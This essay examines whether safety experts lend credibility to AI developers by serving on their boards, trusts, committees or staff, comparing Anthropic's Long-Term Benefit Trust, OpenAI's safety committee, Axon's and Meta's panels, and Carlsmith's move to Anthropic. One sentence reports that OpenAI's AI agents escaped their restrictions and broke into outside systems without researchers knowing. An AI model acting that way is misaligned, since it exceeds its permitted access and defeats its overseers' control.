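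Open Philanthropy's decision to seek influence over OpenAI was easier to defend than the terms it accepted. Open Philanthropy argued that working closely with OpenAI would help it react to events that nobody could predict a decade ahead, yet it secured a board seat for only three years. The seat lapsed at about the time OpenAI began to attract large commercial investment, when a say in its decisions would have been most valuable. One critic, who thought the seat was worth what Open Philanthropy gave for it, considered losing it the real mistake and was surprised that nobody had fought harder to keep it.

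Open Philanthropy might not have been able to get a longer term on the board, and Altman's allies could have outvoted a single director anyway. But by 2020 it had three years of experience inside OpenAI, and it could have published its review without anyone's permission, unless it had agreed to keep the relevant facts confidential. Even a short statement of what the partnership had and hadn't changed would have given donors and job-seekers better information than the optimistic reasons Open Philanthropy had published in 2017.

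## What have other board seats and advisory panels achieved?

Nobody has publicly named an OpenAI decision that went differently because Karnofsky was on the board. That could be typical of such seats or specific to his. Other companies have given worried outsiders votes, vetoes or only a mention in a press release. These arrangements can be compared on the same four points: what the members could formally do, which decisions they demonstrably changed, how the company used their names, and how the arrangement ended or stands now.

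### An investor and a director

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board before Google bought it in 2014. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He has said that he invests in companies whose technology he fears because an investor can hear what developers are doing and argue with them, and because every share he buys is one that a less worried investor can't buy.

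The second reason works only if the company would have raised the same amount anyway. Otherwise the worried investor has funded extra development. This risk is greatest for someone who leads an early round, because other investors often follow the leader's judgement. But if Tallinn displaced other money, he has a better defence than Gardner's arms dealer, who couldn't take credit for the deals he prevented because preventing them was never his aim.

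Tallinn has criticised AI developers despite his investments. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. None of the leading developers paused, including the one he had helped to fund. That April, he told the news site Semafor that having a company focused on safety was great but also meant proliferation. No decision at DeepMind or Anthropic is publicly attributable to him.

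Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, had clearer power as one of only four directors of Anthropic. The others were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that Muehlhauser was stepping down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and that Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, was joining the board.

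The announcement came soon after *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) questioned how Anthropic's board worked. One commenter on that post wished another safety-focused director had replaced Muehlhauser. The commenter had the impression, but was not sure, that Open Philanthropy could have filled the seat for the time being, and thought giving it up looked like a mistake. If that is right, Open Philanthropy gave up a seat at a leading developer for the second time.

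Muehlhauser may have influenced his three colleagues a good deal, but there is no public evidence that he did. His name probably gave Anthropic little credibility with the general public, since few people outside AI policy would have recognised it.

### How Anthropic's Trust works

Anthropic's main answer to the worry that profit will override safety is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic introduced it in 2023 in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. It started with a minority of seats and was due to control a majority within four years. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment that it wasn't yet ready to offer as an example to others.

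The Trust has no direct say over what Anthropic builds. If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could choose directors who might tell the chief executive to hold it back, and replace directors who wouldn't. It is unclear whether the company would have to obey the directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring the company to defer to the board on such a question.

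Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the Trust as able to block major decisions. Anthropic's 2023 account described only a right to be notified of actions that could significantly alter the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example of such an action, and supposes that the notice is meant to let the Trust's directors intervene. Advance notice is still worth having, and OpenAI's directors didn't get it before the release of ChatGPT.

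The Trust was slow to gain its majority and soon lost it. In 2024 Anthropic expected the Trust to elect three of five directors by that November. Anthropic did not announce a majority until Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026. Kreps, another Trust appointee, resigned on 22 May, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders.

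His seat was still empty in early October, according to loops, and the company's charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. So five weeks after the Trust got its majority, Amodei could in principle have won any vote that split the two groups, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat. There is no sign that the board ever split this way, and the trustees probably didn't expect a confrontation, since they left the seat empty for more than four months.

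### Who the trustees are

Most of the first five trustees had close ties to effective altruism. Zach Robinson was running one of the movement's main organisations. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, had been managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator central to the movement, and Kanika Bahl led a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. The fifth, Jason Matheny, ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

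None of the trustees held shares in Anthropic. But Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the movement's largest funders, were early investors, so several trustees belonged to a community with a lot of money at stake in the company they were supposed to check. This is a weaker conflict than owning shares, and nobody has shown that it affected a decision, but it makes "financially disinterested" an incomplete description of those trustees.

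Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left the following April for a government job. Stein-Perlman worried that people without expertise in AI safety might replace the two trustees who had it. That is roughly what happened when Richard Fontaine, whose think tank works on national security, and then Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, joined the Trust. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, became a trustee in July 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported another arrival in October.

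One seat was vacant by November. A later comment under Stein-Perlman's post no longer listed Cuéllar, so the remaining trustees were probably Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, though the same comment noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

The Trust's choice of directors followed a similar pattern. It picked Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Narasimhan and, it seems, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says that Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

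There is a case for directors like Narasimhan, who has spent years getting new drugs past regulators. In 2023 OpenAI's directors understood the dangers of AI but not how to dismiss a powerful chief executive. A director who can read a balance sheet and withstand a hostile staff meeting may do more for safety than a researcher who can't. But somebody on the board also has to recognise a dangerous model, or at least know whom to believe about it.

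Anthropic makes considerable use of its trustees' reputations. Its announcement of Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026), listed his Nobel Prize and his record in the financial crisis, and described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. 杨's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, suggested that Anthropic might have chosen him to signal sound governance before selling shares to the public. Bernanke is known for handling economic crises, so his appointment is good evidence that Anthropic takes the economic effects of AI seriously, but little evidence of whether its models are under control.

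### Who can overrule the Trust

The 2023 rules allowed three ways of changing the Trust, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders. They could also agree one with the directors, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the supermajority required would grow as the technology became more powerful.

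Anthropic presented that last route as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. Stein-Perlman objected that the company hadn't published the size of the supermajority or the agreement that governs the Trust. Stockholders might never need to use their power, because trustees who knew about it could avoid provoking them. He suspected that Anthropic was keeping the terms secret because they would look weak. Companies also keep legal agreements private for ordinary reasons, but Anthropic was asking people to trust it because of this agreement, so the burden was on the company to disclose it.

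Part of the worry was misplaced. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, said that Amazon and Google held non-voting shares, which wouldn't count towards a supermajority. In October 2026, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let stockholders override the Trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The papers for Anthropic's stock market flotation filled in more of the picture. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, sets out five relevant classes of stock:

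| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the votes |
| A | Ordinary investors | General matters, with the remaining votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires it |

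Mowshowitz, who read the October version, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' special shares presumably exist for such votes. If so, Stein-Perlman was right that somebody could override the trustees but wrong about who. Outside investors have little power to do it, but the people running the company can with their staff's support.

This resembles what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when almost all the employees sided with their chief executive against the board. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic has given its employees a formal role. That role could protect safety if Anthropic's staff are more cautious than its leaders, or if the trustees one day put profit first. But employees own shares and admire their founders, and they would be a poor safeguard if they and the founders wanted to go ahead with something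 the trustees thought reckless.

The Trust's majority on the board is also narrow. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the Trust elects four of the seven directors, but one of the four needs a further approval. The founders' shares alone decide the other three seats. Without approval for its fourth choice, the Trust would again have three directors against the founders' three.

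Existing trustees choose new ones, but must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Because the Trust controls the board, stock exchange rules don't require Anthropic to make that committee independent. Reuters reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. Notice doesn't give the committee a veto, but it means that an executive whom the trustees might one day have to restrain will hear about each candidate before the appointment.

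Anthropic's filing describes the Trust as intended to be independent, and it is in the sense that trustees own no shares and don't need the founders' votes to stay in office. But the Trust has never publicly opposed Anthropic's management, so nobody knows whether it would remain independent in a serious disagreement. The only decisions that outsiders can trace to it are its appointments.

### OpenAI's safety committee

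After the crisis of 2023, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 that at first included Altman. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had been examining the plan for a year. OpenAI's original proposal would have left its nonprofit with little to do beyond making grants. Under the final terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes all the company's directors. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

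On paper, this is the strongest power any of these bodies has. OpenAI's committee can refuse directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to replace directors and rely on the new ones to act. The power is also written into an agreement with California's attorney general, who can go to court if OpenAI breaks it. Anthropic's Trust has no comparable outside enforcer.

Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group assesses each model's risks, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee acts only after that decision, so it has to interrupt a launch that the chief executive already wants, probably with customers waiting and rivals about to release something similar.

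When the new structure took effect, the committee had no permanent staff of its own and four part-time members: Kolter, the former general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, the only director involved in firing Altman who kept his seat. OpenAI had to give the foundation access to information and employees. But using that access well requires knowing what to ask, and four people with other jobs can examine only part of what thousands of employees produce.

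Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker she thought it would be hard for them not to be dazzled by the potential profits. The foundation owns 26 percent of the company, so its charitable work also benefits when the company sells more. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, which lessens the problem in his case.

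It isn't known whether the committee has ever stopped a release. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had blocked or modified one, because the committee's proceedings were confidential. This secrecy makes its record almost impossible to judge, since outsiders can't tell whether the committee is idle or effective. It could be effective without ever refusing anything if staff fix problems early because they expect it to object.

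### Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, was joining its board and the safety committee. He would also attend meetings of the commercial company's board as a non-voting observer. The appointment came after several incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing.

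OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general required the foundation to add another director who wasn't on the company's board, so the appointment itself shows little about OpenAI's attitude to safety. The choice of Christiano is better evidence, because OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone far less likely to embarrass it.

The announcement called Christiano an "independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and said that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions made the foundation stronger. It quoted him as saying that alignment remained difficult and that he was excited to help. But in his own statement, published the same day, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three,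 but warned that these figures expressed his beliefs and didn't come from a precise model.

In its announcement, OpenAI said that it had recruited an independent expert, but not that he thought its current course unacceptably dangerous. Christiano had made that view public himself, which is about as much as a new director can do. He also asked people to judge OpenAI and other developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Anyone who follows that advice will give no weight to his presence on the board. Yet he added that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members and OpenAI's leaders took these issues, and coming from him that is reassuring, whether or not he intended it to be.

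The press noticed Christiano's warning. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch report, quoted his view that OpenAI wasn't on track. A Ukrainian version of the same report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), also quoted this view but left out his sentence saying that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called the appointment a very political signal and not a reassuring one. These reporters didn't treat his arrival as proof that OpenAI was safe, though a few news stories can't show what the public thought.

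Christiano's career makes his appointment even harder to read as approval. He has been a trustee of Anthropic and is now a director of its main rival, and his willingness to help oversee both companies doesn't imply that either is better. In terms of the earlier example, his likelihood ratio is probably close to 1, as he has said publicly.

Apart from any effect on reputation, the appointment limited Christiano's work for the US government. He also advises its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, and he agreed to withdraw there from all model evaluations and from anything concerning OpenAI. The government therefore lost his help with the work he knew best when OpenAI gained him as an expert overseer. It is too early to tell whether what he accomplishes on the committee will justify that loss.

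### Two panels that collapsed

Google's external advisory council on AI lasted about nine days. Google announced its eight members in March 2019 and planned four meetings that year to discuss difficult questions raised by its AI principles. The members could only give advice. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew, and Google dissolved the council in early April before it met.

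The council changed no decisions, so Google got only its members' names, which became a liability within days. The employees' complaint was unusual because they thought Google was lending its respectability to James by treating her opinions as worth consulting. A company that wants credibility from a varied group of advisers also gives some to each of them, and its staff may object.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018 with experts on policing, law and technology. The board couldn't bind the company, but it could publish its views. In its first report, in June 2019, it concluded that face recognition wasn't reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras. Axon accepted this conclusion and said it wouldn't sell the feature for the time being.

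This is a rare case in which an advisory panel made a specific public recommendation and the company publicly followed it. The decision may have been convenient for Axon, which wasn't yet selling face recognition on its cameras and so had no customers to disappoint. Even so, Axon dominated the American market for body cameras, so its decision probably kept face recognition off many police officers' cameras.

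The board broke up over armed drones. In 2022 Axon asked it about a small trial in which police would use drones carrying Tasers, and the members voted eight to four against. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger proposal for Taser drones that could be installed in schools to stop shootings. Members said they had pleaded with the company to hold back. Within days nine of the twelve had resigned, and Axon paused the project.

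The resignations almost certainly contributed to the pause by turning a strange product announcement into a story about experts abandoning the company. But many other people were also criticising the plan, and Smith said he was pausing to consult more widely. The members who left gave up years of regular access, and Axon replaced their board with a new advisory council. The longer record is discouraging because in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list, the kind of use the old board had persuaded the company to avoid.

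The face recognition decision therefore lasted about six years, a fairly long time in a fast-moving industry. An expert who wins such a promise should probably ask what will hold the company to it after she leaves.

The resignations at least stopped Axon from claiming the departing members' support. Their names had reassured the public because people thought they were likely to object, and they did. By resigning together and explaining why, they made it hard for Axon to present the matter as one person's disappointment. If three had left quietly over several months, the company could have replaced them and carried on.

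### What the Oversight Board's members recommend

Meta announced its Oversight Board in 2019 to review the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In July 2026, two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos, argued in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI companies should set up bodies that decide specific questions and publish their reasons.

They wanted members to have fixed, staggered terms and be removable by the company only for cause, and they wanted funding that the company couldn't take back. The body should choose its own members and apply standards that the company can't change when they become inconvenient. Some of its decisions should be binding, and the company should have to respond publicly to the rest.

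Yoshino and Lemos praised Anthropic's Trust as innovative but criticized its "near-total opacity", its one-year terms and shareholders' poorly understood power to override it. The November filing addressed some of these complaints and confirmed that trustees serve one-year terms, though they can be reappointed without limit. OpenAI's committee has stronger binding power than the Trust but does poorly at publishing its reasons.

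The Oversight Board has a much longer public record than either. By its members' account, it has issued more than 200 decisions, and Meta has had to obey its orders to restore or remove individual posts. It has also made over 300 recommendations, about 75 percent of which Meta adopted wholly or partly. The board did the counting itself, and "partly" could mean anything from slight to nearly full adoption.

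Obeying also costs Meta very little, because restoring one post doesn't affect its profits, whereas delaying an AI model could cost billions of dollars. Although Meta had followed the board's rulings in hundreds of small cases, it acted without the board's advice on a much larger decision in January 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the announcement as hasty.

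### Which features went with influence

| Arrangement | Formal power | Decisions it is known to have changed | Use of members' names | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn at DeepMind and Anthropic | Shares, and a board seat at DeepMind | None | Little | Left DeepMind's board; critical of the industry |
| Muehlhauser at Anthropic | One vote in four | None | Little | Left in 2024 |
| Anthropic's Trust | Elects four of seven directors | Appointments only | Prominent | Continuing; no public conflict so far |
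| OpenAI's safety committee | Can halt releases | None; proceedings are secret | Prominent | Continuing |
| Google's council | Advice | None | Prominent, for nine days | Dissolved before meeting |
| Axon's board | Advice, with published reports | Face recognition, for about six years | Prominent | Nine of twelve resigned in 2022 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding on individual posts | More than 200 cases | Prominent | Continuing |

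Formal power is a poor guide to documented influence. Axon's board changed a product even though it could only advise, while OpenAI's committee can stop any release but hasn't visibly changed anything. Axon's board and Meta's both considered specific questions and published their answers, so each company had to comply or be seen to refuse.

That comparison is biased, because publishing also makes influence easier to detect. If Muehlhauser had talked Anthropic out of something reckless in 2023, the table would still list his achievement as "none". Published advice sometimes works, but outsiders have no good reason to conclude that secret advice has either succeeded or failed.

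How much a company has at stake seems to matter more than how its oversight body is designed. Axon gave way over a feature it wasn't selling, and Meta gives way over single posts. When members opposed something their company's leaders badly wanted, as at Axon in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, they lost their places within days, though Axon did pause the project. No safety body has yet publicly stopped a leading AI developer from releasing a major model that its chief executive wanted to release. Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's committee exist for that situation, so their records so far are weak evidence of whether they would work.

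These seven arrangements are a small sample, and they weren't chosen at random. They are the famous ones, and they probably include too many spectacular failures, since a panel that quietly improves a product doesn't make the news. They also aren't independent. Christiano appears in two of them, and Open Philanthropy's staff, funders or advisers were involved in several. If those people were unusually good or bad at influencing companies, their results might not apply to a trade unionist or a retired regulator in the same seat.

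## When does working for a company, or recommending it, count as endorsement?

Few safety experts will sit on an AI developer's board, but many have taken ordinary jobs at AI developers or advised others to. An employee contributes labour as well as their reputation, and a careers adviser can send a company many employees without dealing with it directly. Employees and advisers can do this without approving of the company, and can say publicly that they do not approve of it.

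Carlsmith said so at length in his November 2025 essay on leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, eventually leading a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. At Anthropic he would help write the document that sets out how Claude, the company's AI model, should behave. His arrival might well reassure people who knew his work.

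### Carlsmith's disclaimer

Carlsmith feared signalling an "inaccurate degree of endorsement", and thought this might be partly unavoidable. He wrote the essay partly so that anyone who cared could find out how much he approved.

He did approve of Anthropic to some extent. He thought it probably did more good than harm, because it was unusually likely to do useful things that leading developers are well placed to do. He also felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he said his decision didn't depend on this judgment. He knew safety researchers at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful, and he thought they were right to work there.

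That affects what outsiders can infer about Carlsmith's opinion of Anthropic from his job. In the Bayesian model, an expert who would join a harmful company as readily as a good one tells outsiders nothing by joining. Carlsmith isn't quite in that position, because he would have been less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. So his choice is some evidence that he thinks better of Anthropic than of those competitors, but hardly any evidence that he thinks Anthropic is safe.

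He said plainly that he doesn't. He thought the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. In his view, no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person.

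He also didn't think that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he knew of, which came down to being lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. He argued that the medical and economic benefits didn't justify the danger, and that the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else would do so anyway. He thought a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid every company to try. But he didn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, because some rivals seemed determined to carry on whatever it did.

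This concedes most of what critics of AI developers allege, including that the developers expose people to a grave risk without their consent. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, knowing this adds to his blame. But the concession largely answers Donohue's charge that people like him let others draw a false conclusion from their presence, because anyone who finishes the essay knows what he thinks.

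He also said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from doing roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted to do. If he came to think that working there was a mistake, he hoped he would simply admit it and resign, though he expected that if he did leave, it would most likely be for better work elsewhere. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that the company would do so.

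These conditions are sincere but too loose for outsiders to learn much about Anthropic from the fact that he is still there. Had he promised to resign if Anthropic released a model that failed a particular test, outsiders could treat his staying as evidence that it hadn't. He also said that he wouldn't feel obliged to defend the company, or to speak out every time he disagreed with it, so his silence on a particular decision shouldn't count as approval.

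### Who reads a disclaimer?

The essay is several thousand words long and has 25 footnotes. A person who learns from a conference programme that Carlsmith works at Anthropic is unlikely to look up the essay. Suppose 10,000 people hear about his job and 1,000 read the essay. Even if every reader stops giving Anthropic undeserved credit for hiring him, the other 9,000 people haven't been corrected.

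That calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because people who hear the news won't all be equally impressed. His name means most to people who work in AI safety, who are also the most likely to have read his reasons. People who have never heard of him won't trust Anthropic more because of his name, so they don't need the disclaimer. The disclaimer probably fails most often with people in between, such as an official who knows he is a respected writer on AI risk but doesn't follow the forums where he posts.

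Disclaimers also get lost as news spreads. One report of Christiano's appointment at OpenAI left out his one-sentence disclaimer.

Some readers of Carlsmith's essay were unconvinced. One commenter thought it read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused him of "tying himself in knots" to accept a job he knew was unconscionable. The commenter thought Carlsmith could do more good as a lobbyist, a diplomat or a public advocate for an international treaty. At one point, 16 readers had marked that they disagreed with the comment and 3 that they agreed. Another reader pointed out that some of the 16 may have objected more to the accusation of bad faith than to the argument.

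The commenter was wrong to see a contradiction. A person can think that nobody should be building something and also that, since people are building it, the project will go better with her help. Whether it will is a separate question about influence. But the complaint does show a limit of disclaimers. Carlsmith told readers that he disapproved of a great deal, and then went to work for Anthropic anyway. To someone who thinks that working on the project is itself wrong, being honest about it changes little.

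Another reader found Carlsmith so thoughtful and earnest that the essay made them feel good about his move. This is a reasonable response to an honest person. It also suggests that a careful disclaimer, even one made up mostly of reasons for alarm, can make the decision look better judged than a bare announcement would.

Readers also asked why Anthropic itself said so little of this publicly. One had the impression that many employees shared Carlsmith's views, but couldn't see those views guiding the company's lobbying, and suggested that staff press the policy team about it. Another asked why several other Anthropic employees had signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it, but Carlsmith hadn't. He replied that he wanted to think harder about the condition on public support and might still sign.

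### Recommending the job but not the company

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, gives career advice and runs a job board that has listed jobs at the leading AI developers. In 2024, after several safety researchers had left OpenAI, Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board.

80,000 Hours answered that it didn't mean a listing on its job board as an endorsement of the employer. The board was meant to help people find jobs in which they could work on the most pressing problems or gain the skills to do so, and some of those jobs were at organisations whose missions 80,000 Hours staff disagreed with. But 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in OpenAI and had cut its OpenAI listings to jobs that dealt directly with safety or security.

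Recommending a job doesn't have to mean endorsing the employer. A medical charity, for example, can advertise for prison doctors without approving of the prison. But the distinction is harder to maintain on a job board, where a developer's vacancies appear beside those of charities and research institutes. Newcomers could take this for approval, as Hoffman feared they would with Open Philanthropy's grant. Listing only safety posts helps, because it ties the recommendation to particular work, but readers who don't know about the developer's other vacancies can't tell that 80,000 Hours left them out.

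A job board can correct a false impression more easily than Carlsmith could, since a warning printed next to a vacancy reaches everyone who sees the vacancy. In other respects a job board is harder to defend, because an employee may gain some influence over the company in return for the credibility she lends it, while a job board can claim only whatever influence its recruits go on to have.

Carlsmith also thought Anthropic might already be taking too much of the safety field's talent, which could encourage groupthink, make people less willing to criticise the company, and leave nonprofits and governments short of staff. He accepted adding to the problem because the work suited him unusually well. The problem weighs more on advisers than on individuals, because an adviser who sends many people to one employer can't give that reason for all of them.

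### Did support from the safety field help to build Anthropic?

In 2025 one critic complained that 80,000 Hours was still recommending Anthropic to engineers after the company had moved from internal research towards selling its models to Amazon and the military. According to the critic, when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, saying they wanted to put safety first, prominent people in the field urged engineers to apply and wealthy allies funded the first investment rounds. Anthropic could then approach investors who didn't share these concerns about safety, and Amazon eventually invested $8 billion.

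On this account, the field had made the same mistake before, with DeepMind and then with OpenAI. Each time, the founders talk about danger, which attracts worried engineers and the first money. The company comes to depend on a technology giant, and its early supporters lose faith in it and move on to the next set of founders.

The critic's best evidence that supporters had misjudged Anthropic is the contrast between what it told the public and what it told investors. In March 2023 it said publicly that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The following month TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic said it planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best at the time. Some people in the safety field learned of this plan from the press.

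The critic also argued that trust in Anthropic's founders had clouded other people's judgement. Amodei and several other future founders had enlarged OpenAI's language models enormously within about three years. The critic thought everyone in the field would have called this reckless if people with no interest in safety had done it, but they hesitated because the people doing it were trusted colleagues. Cover would look like this inside a small professional community, but it is hard to prove, since some people kept quiet because they agreed with the founders.

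The argument about recruitment and money is also suggestive but incomplete, because it shows only that the support came before the growth, not that the growth required it. Amazon presumably invested because the models could make money. Approval from the safety field probably mattered most at the start, when Anthropic had no product and Tallinn led its first large funding round. The critic acknowledged that the analysis was not balanced.

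Carlsmith gave a partial reply in his footnotes. He found it plausible that Anthropic had gained credibility with safety-minded people and investors by seeming reluctant to advance the frontier of AI. But Anthropic had made sacrifices to hold back, which suggested to him that the reluctance was real when Anthropic expressed it. He thought benefiting from a sincere intention that doesn't last is different from breaking a promise.

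That defends the founders' honesty fairly well, assuming they made no firm promise. But an engineer who joined in 2022 because of the reluctance and found herself building frontier models in 2024 still misplaced her trust, even if nobody lied to her.

The critic granted that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI in releasing models, but thought this was a poor standard, because a less reckless company can still be reckless. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of standard. People who recommend Anthropic usually compare it with other developers, whereas its critics compare it with a company that refuses to build anything it can't control.

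### What employees are free to say

An employee's disclaimer is of little use if she has to leave out her most serious concerns, and outsiders can't learn about a company's faults from a former employee who has promised not to criticise it. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it or mention that the agreements existed, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. After the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the practice, OpenAI dropped it and released most former employees from their agreements.

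Anthropic had secret non-disparagement agreements too. Carlsmith thought this was bad, and wrote that the company had since stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones. A public comment about the agreements by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, also seemed misleading to him, and McCandlish later clarified it.

The secrecy misled outsiders more than the ban on criticism did. If everyone knows that former employees can't criticise a company, nobody takes their silence for satisfaction. When the ban is secret, people who leave quietly seem to have had no complaints.

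Carlsmith settled the terms for his public writing before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally up to date on what he plans to write about AI, and he showed them the essay before he published it.

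These terms are generous for an employee of a large company, but Anthropic must still approve what he writes about how it decides what Claude should be like, the subject he has the best evidence on. Companies have ordinary reasons for such rules, such as protecting trade secrets. But outsiders should give more weight to his general opinions about AI, which nobody has to approve, than to anything reassuring he may publish about his own project.

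He also expected less formal pressures. Employees are busy, they know confidential things, and the public scrutinises what they say about AI differently once they work for an AI company. He thought there was a more principled reason for restraint too. Anthropic's warnings about misaligned AI are unusually credible because it is a leader in the industry, so it should choose carefully when to issue them. If he is right, some silence is strategic, though outsiders can't distinguish it from contentment or fear.

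Several readers were more concerned about Carlsmith's shares in the company. One argued that someone who helps decide how an AI model should behave shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the honest answer is to stop. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, since shareholding employees would lose money, possibly a great deal, if Anthropic left the race. But he also cared about what he could donate, helping his family and being free to choose his later work. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep the question open. He had already said that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall in value.

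Another Anthropic employee thought that the shares had almost no effect on their own judgement compared with other pressures: a secure, high-status job, the views of the people around them, a wish not to hurt anyone's feelings, and the appeal of knowing things outsiders don't. A reader objected that people often don't notice what influences them. Both could be right. Loyalty to colleagues may well influence employees more than money does, since they see their colleagues every day and seldom think about their shares. But their colleagues hold shares too, so a warning that could damage the company could also lose all of them money.

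Holding shares might make an employee's warnings more persuasive inside the company, because she is arguing against her own interest. Shares seem to make her warnings less persuasive to outsiders, because many people assume that talk of extinction is good for an AI company's business and suspect anyone who would profit from it.

### Coxon resigns and his colleagues agree

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

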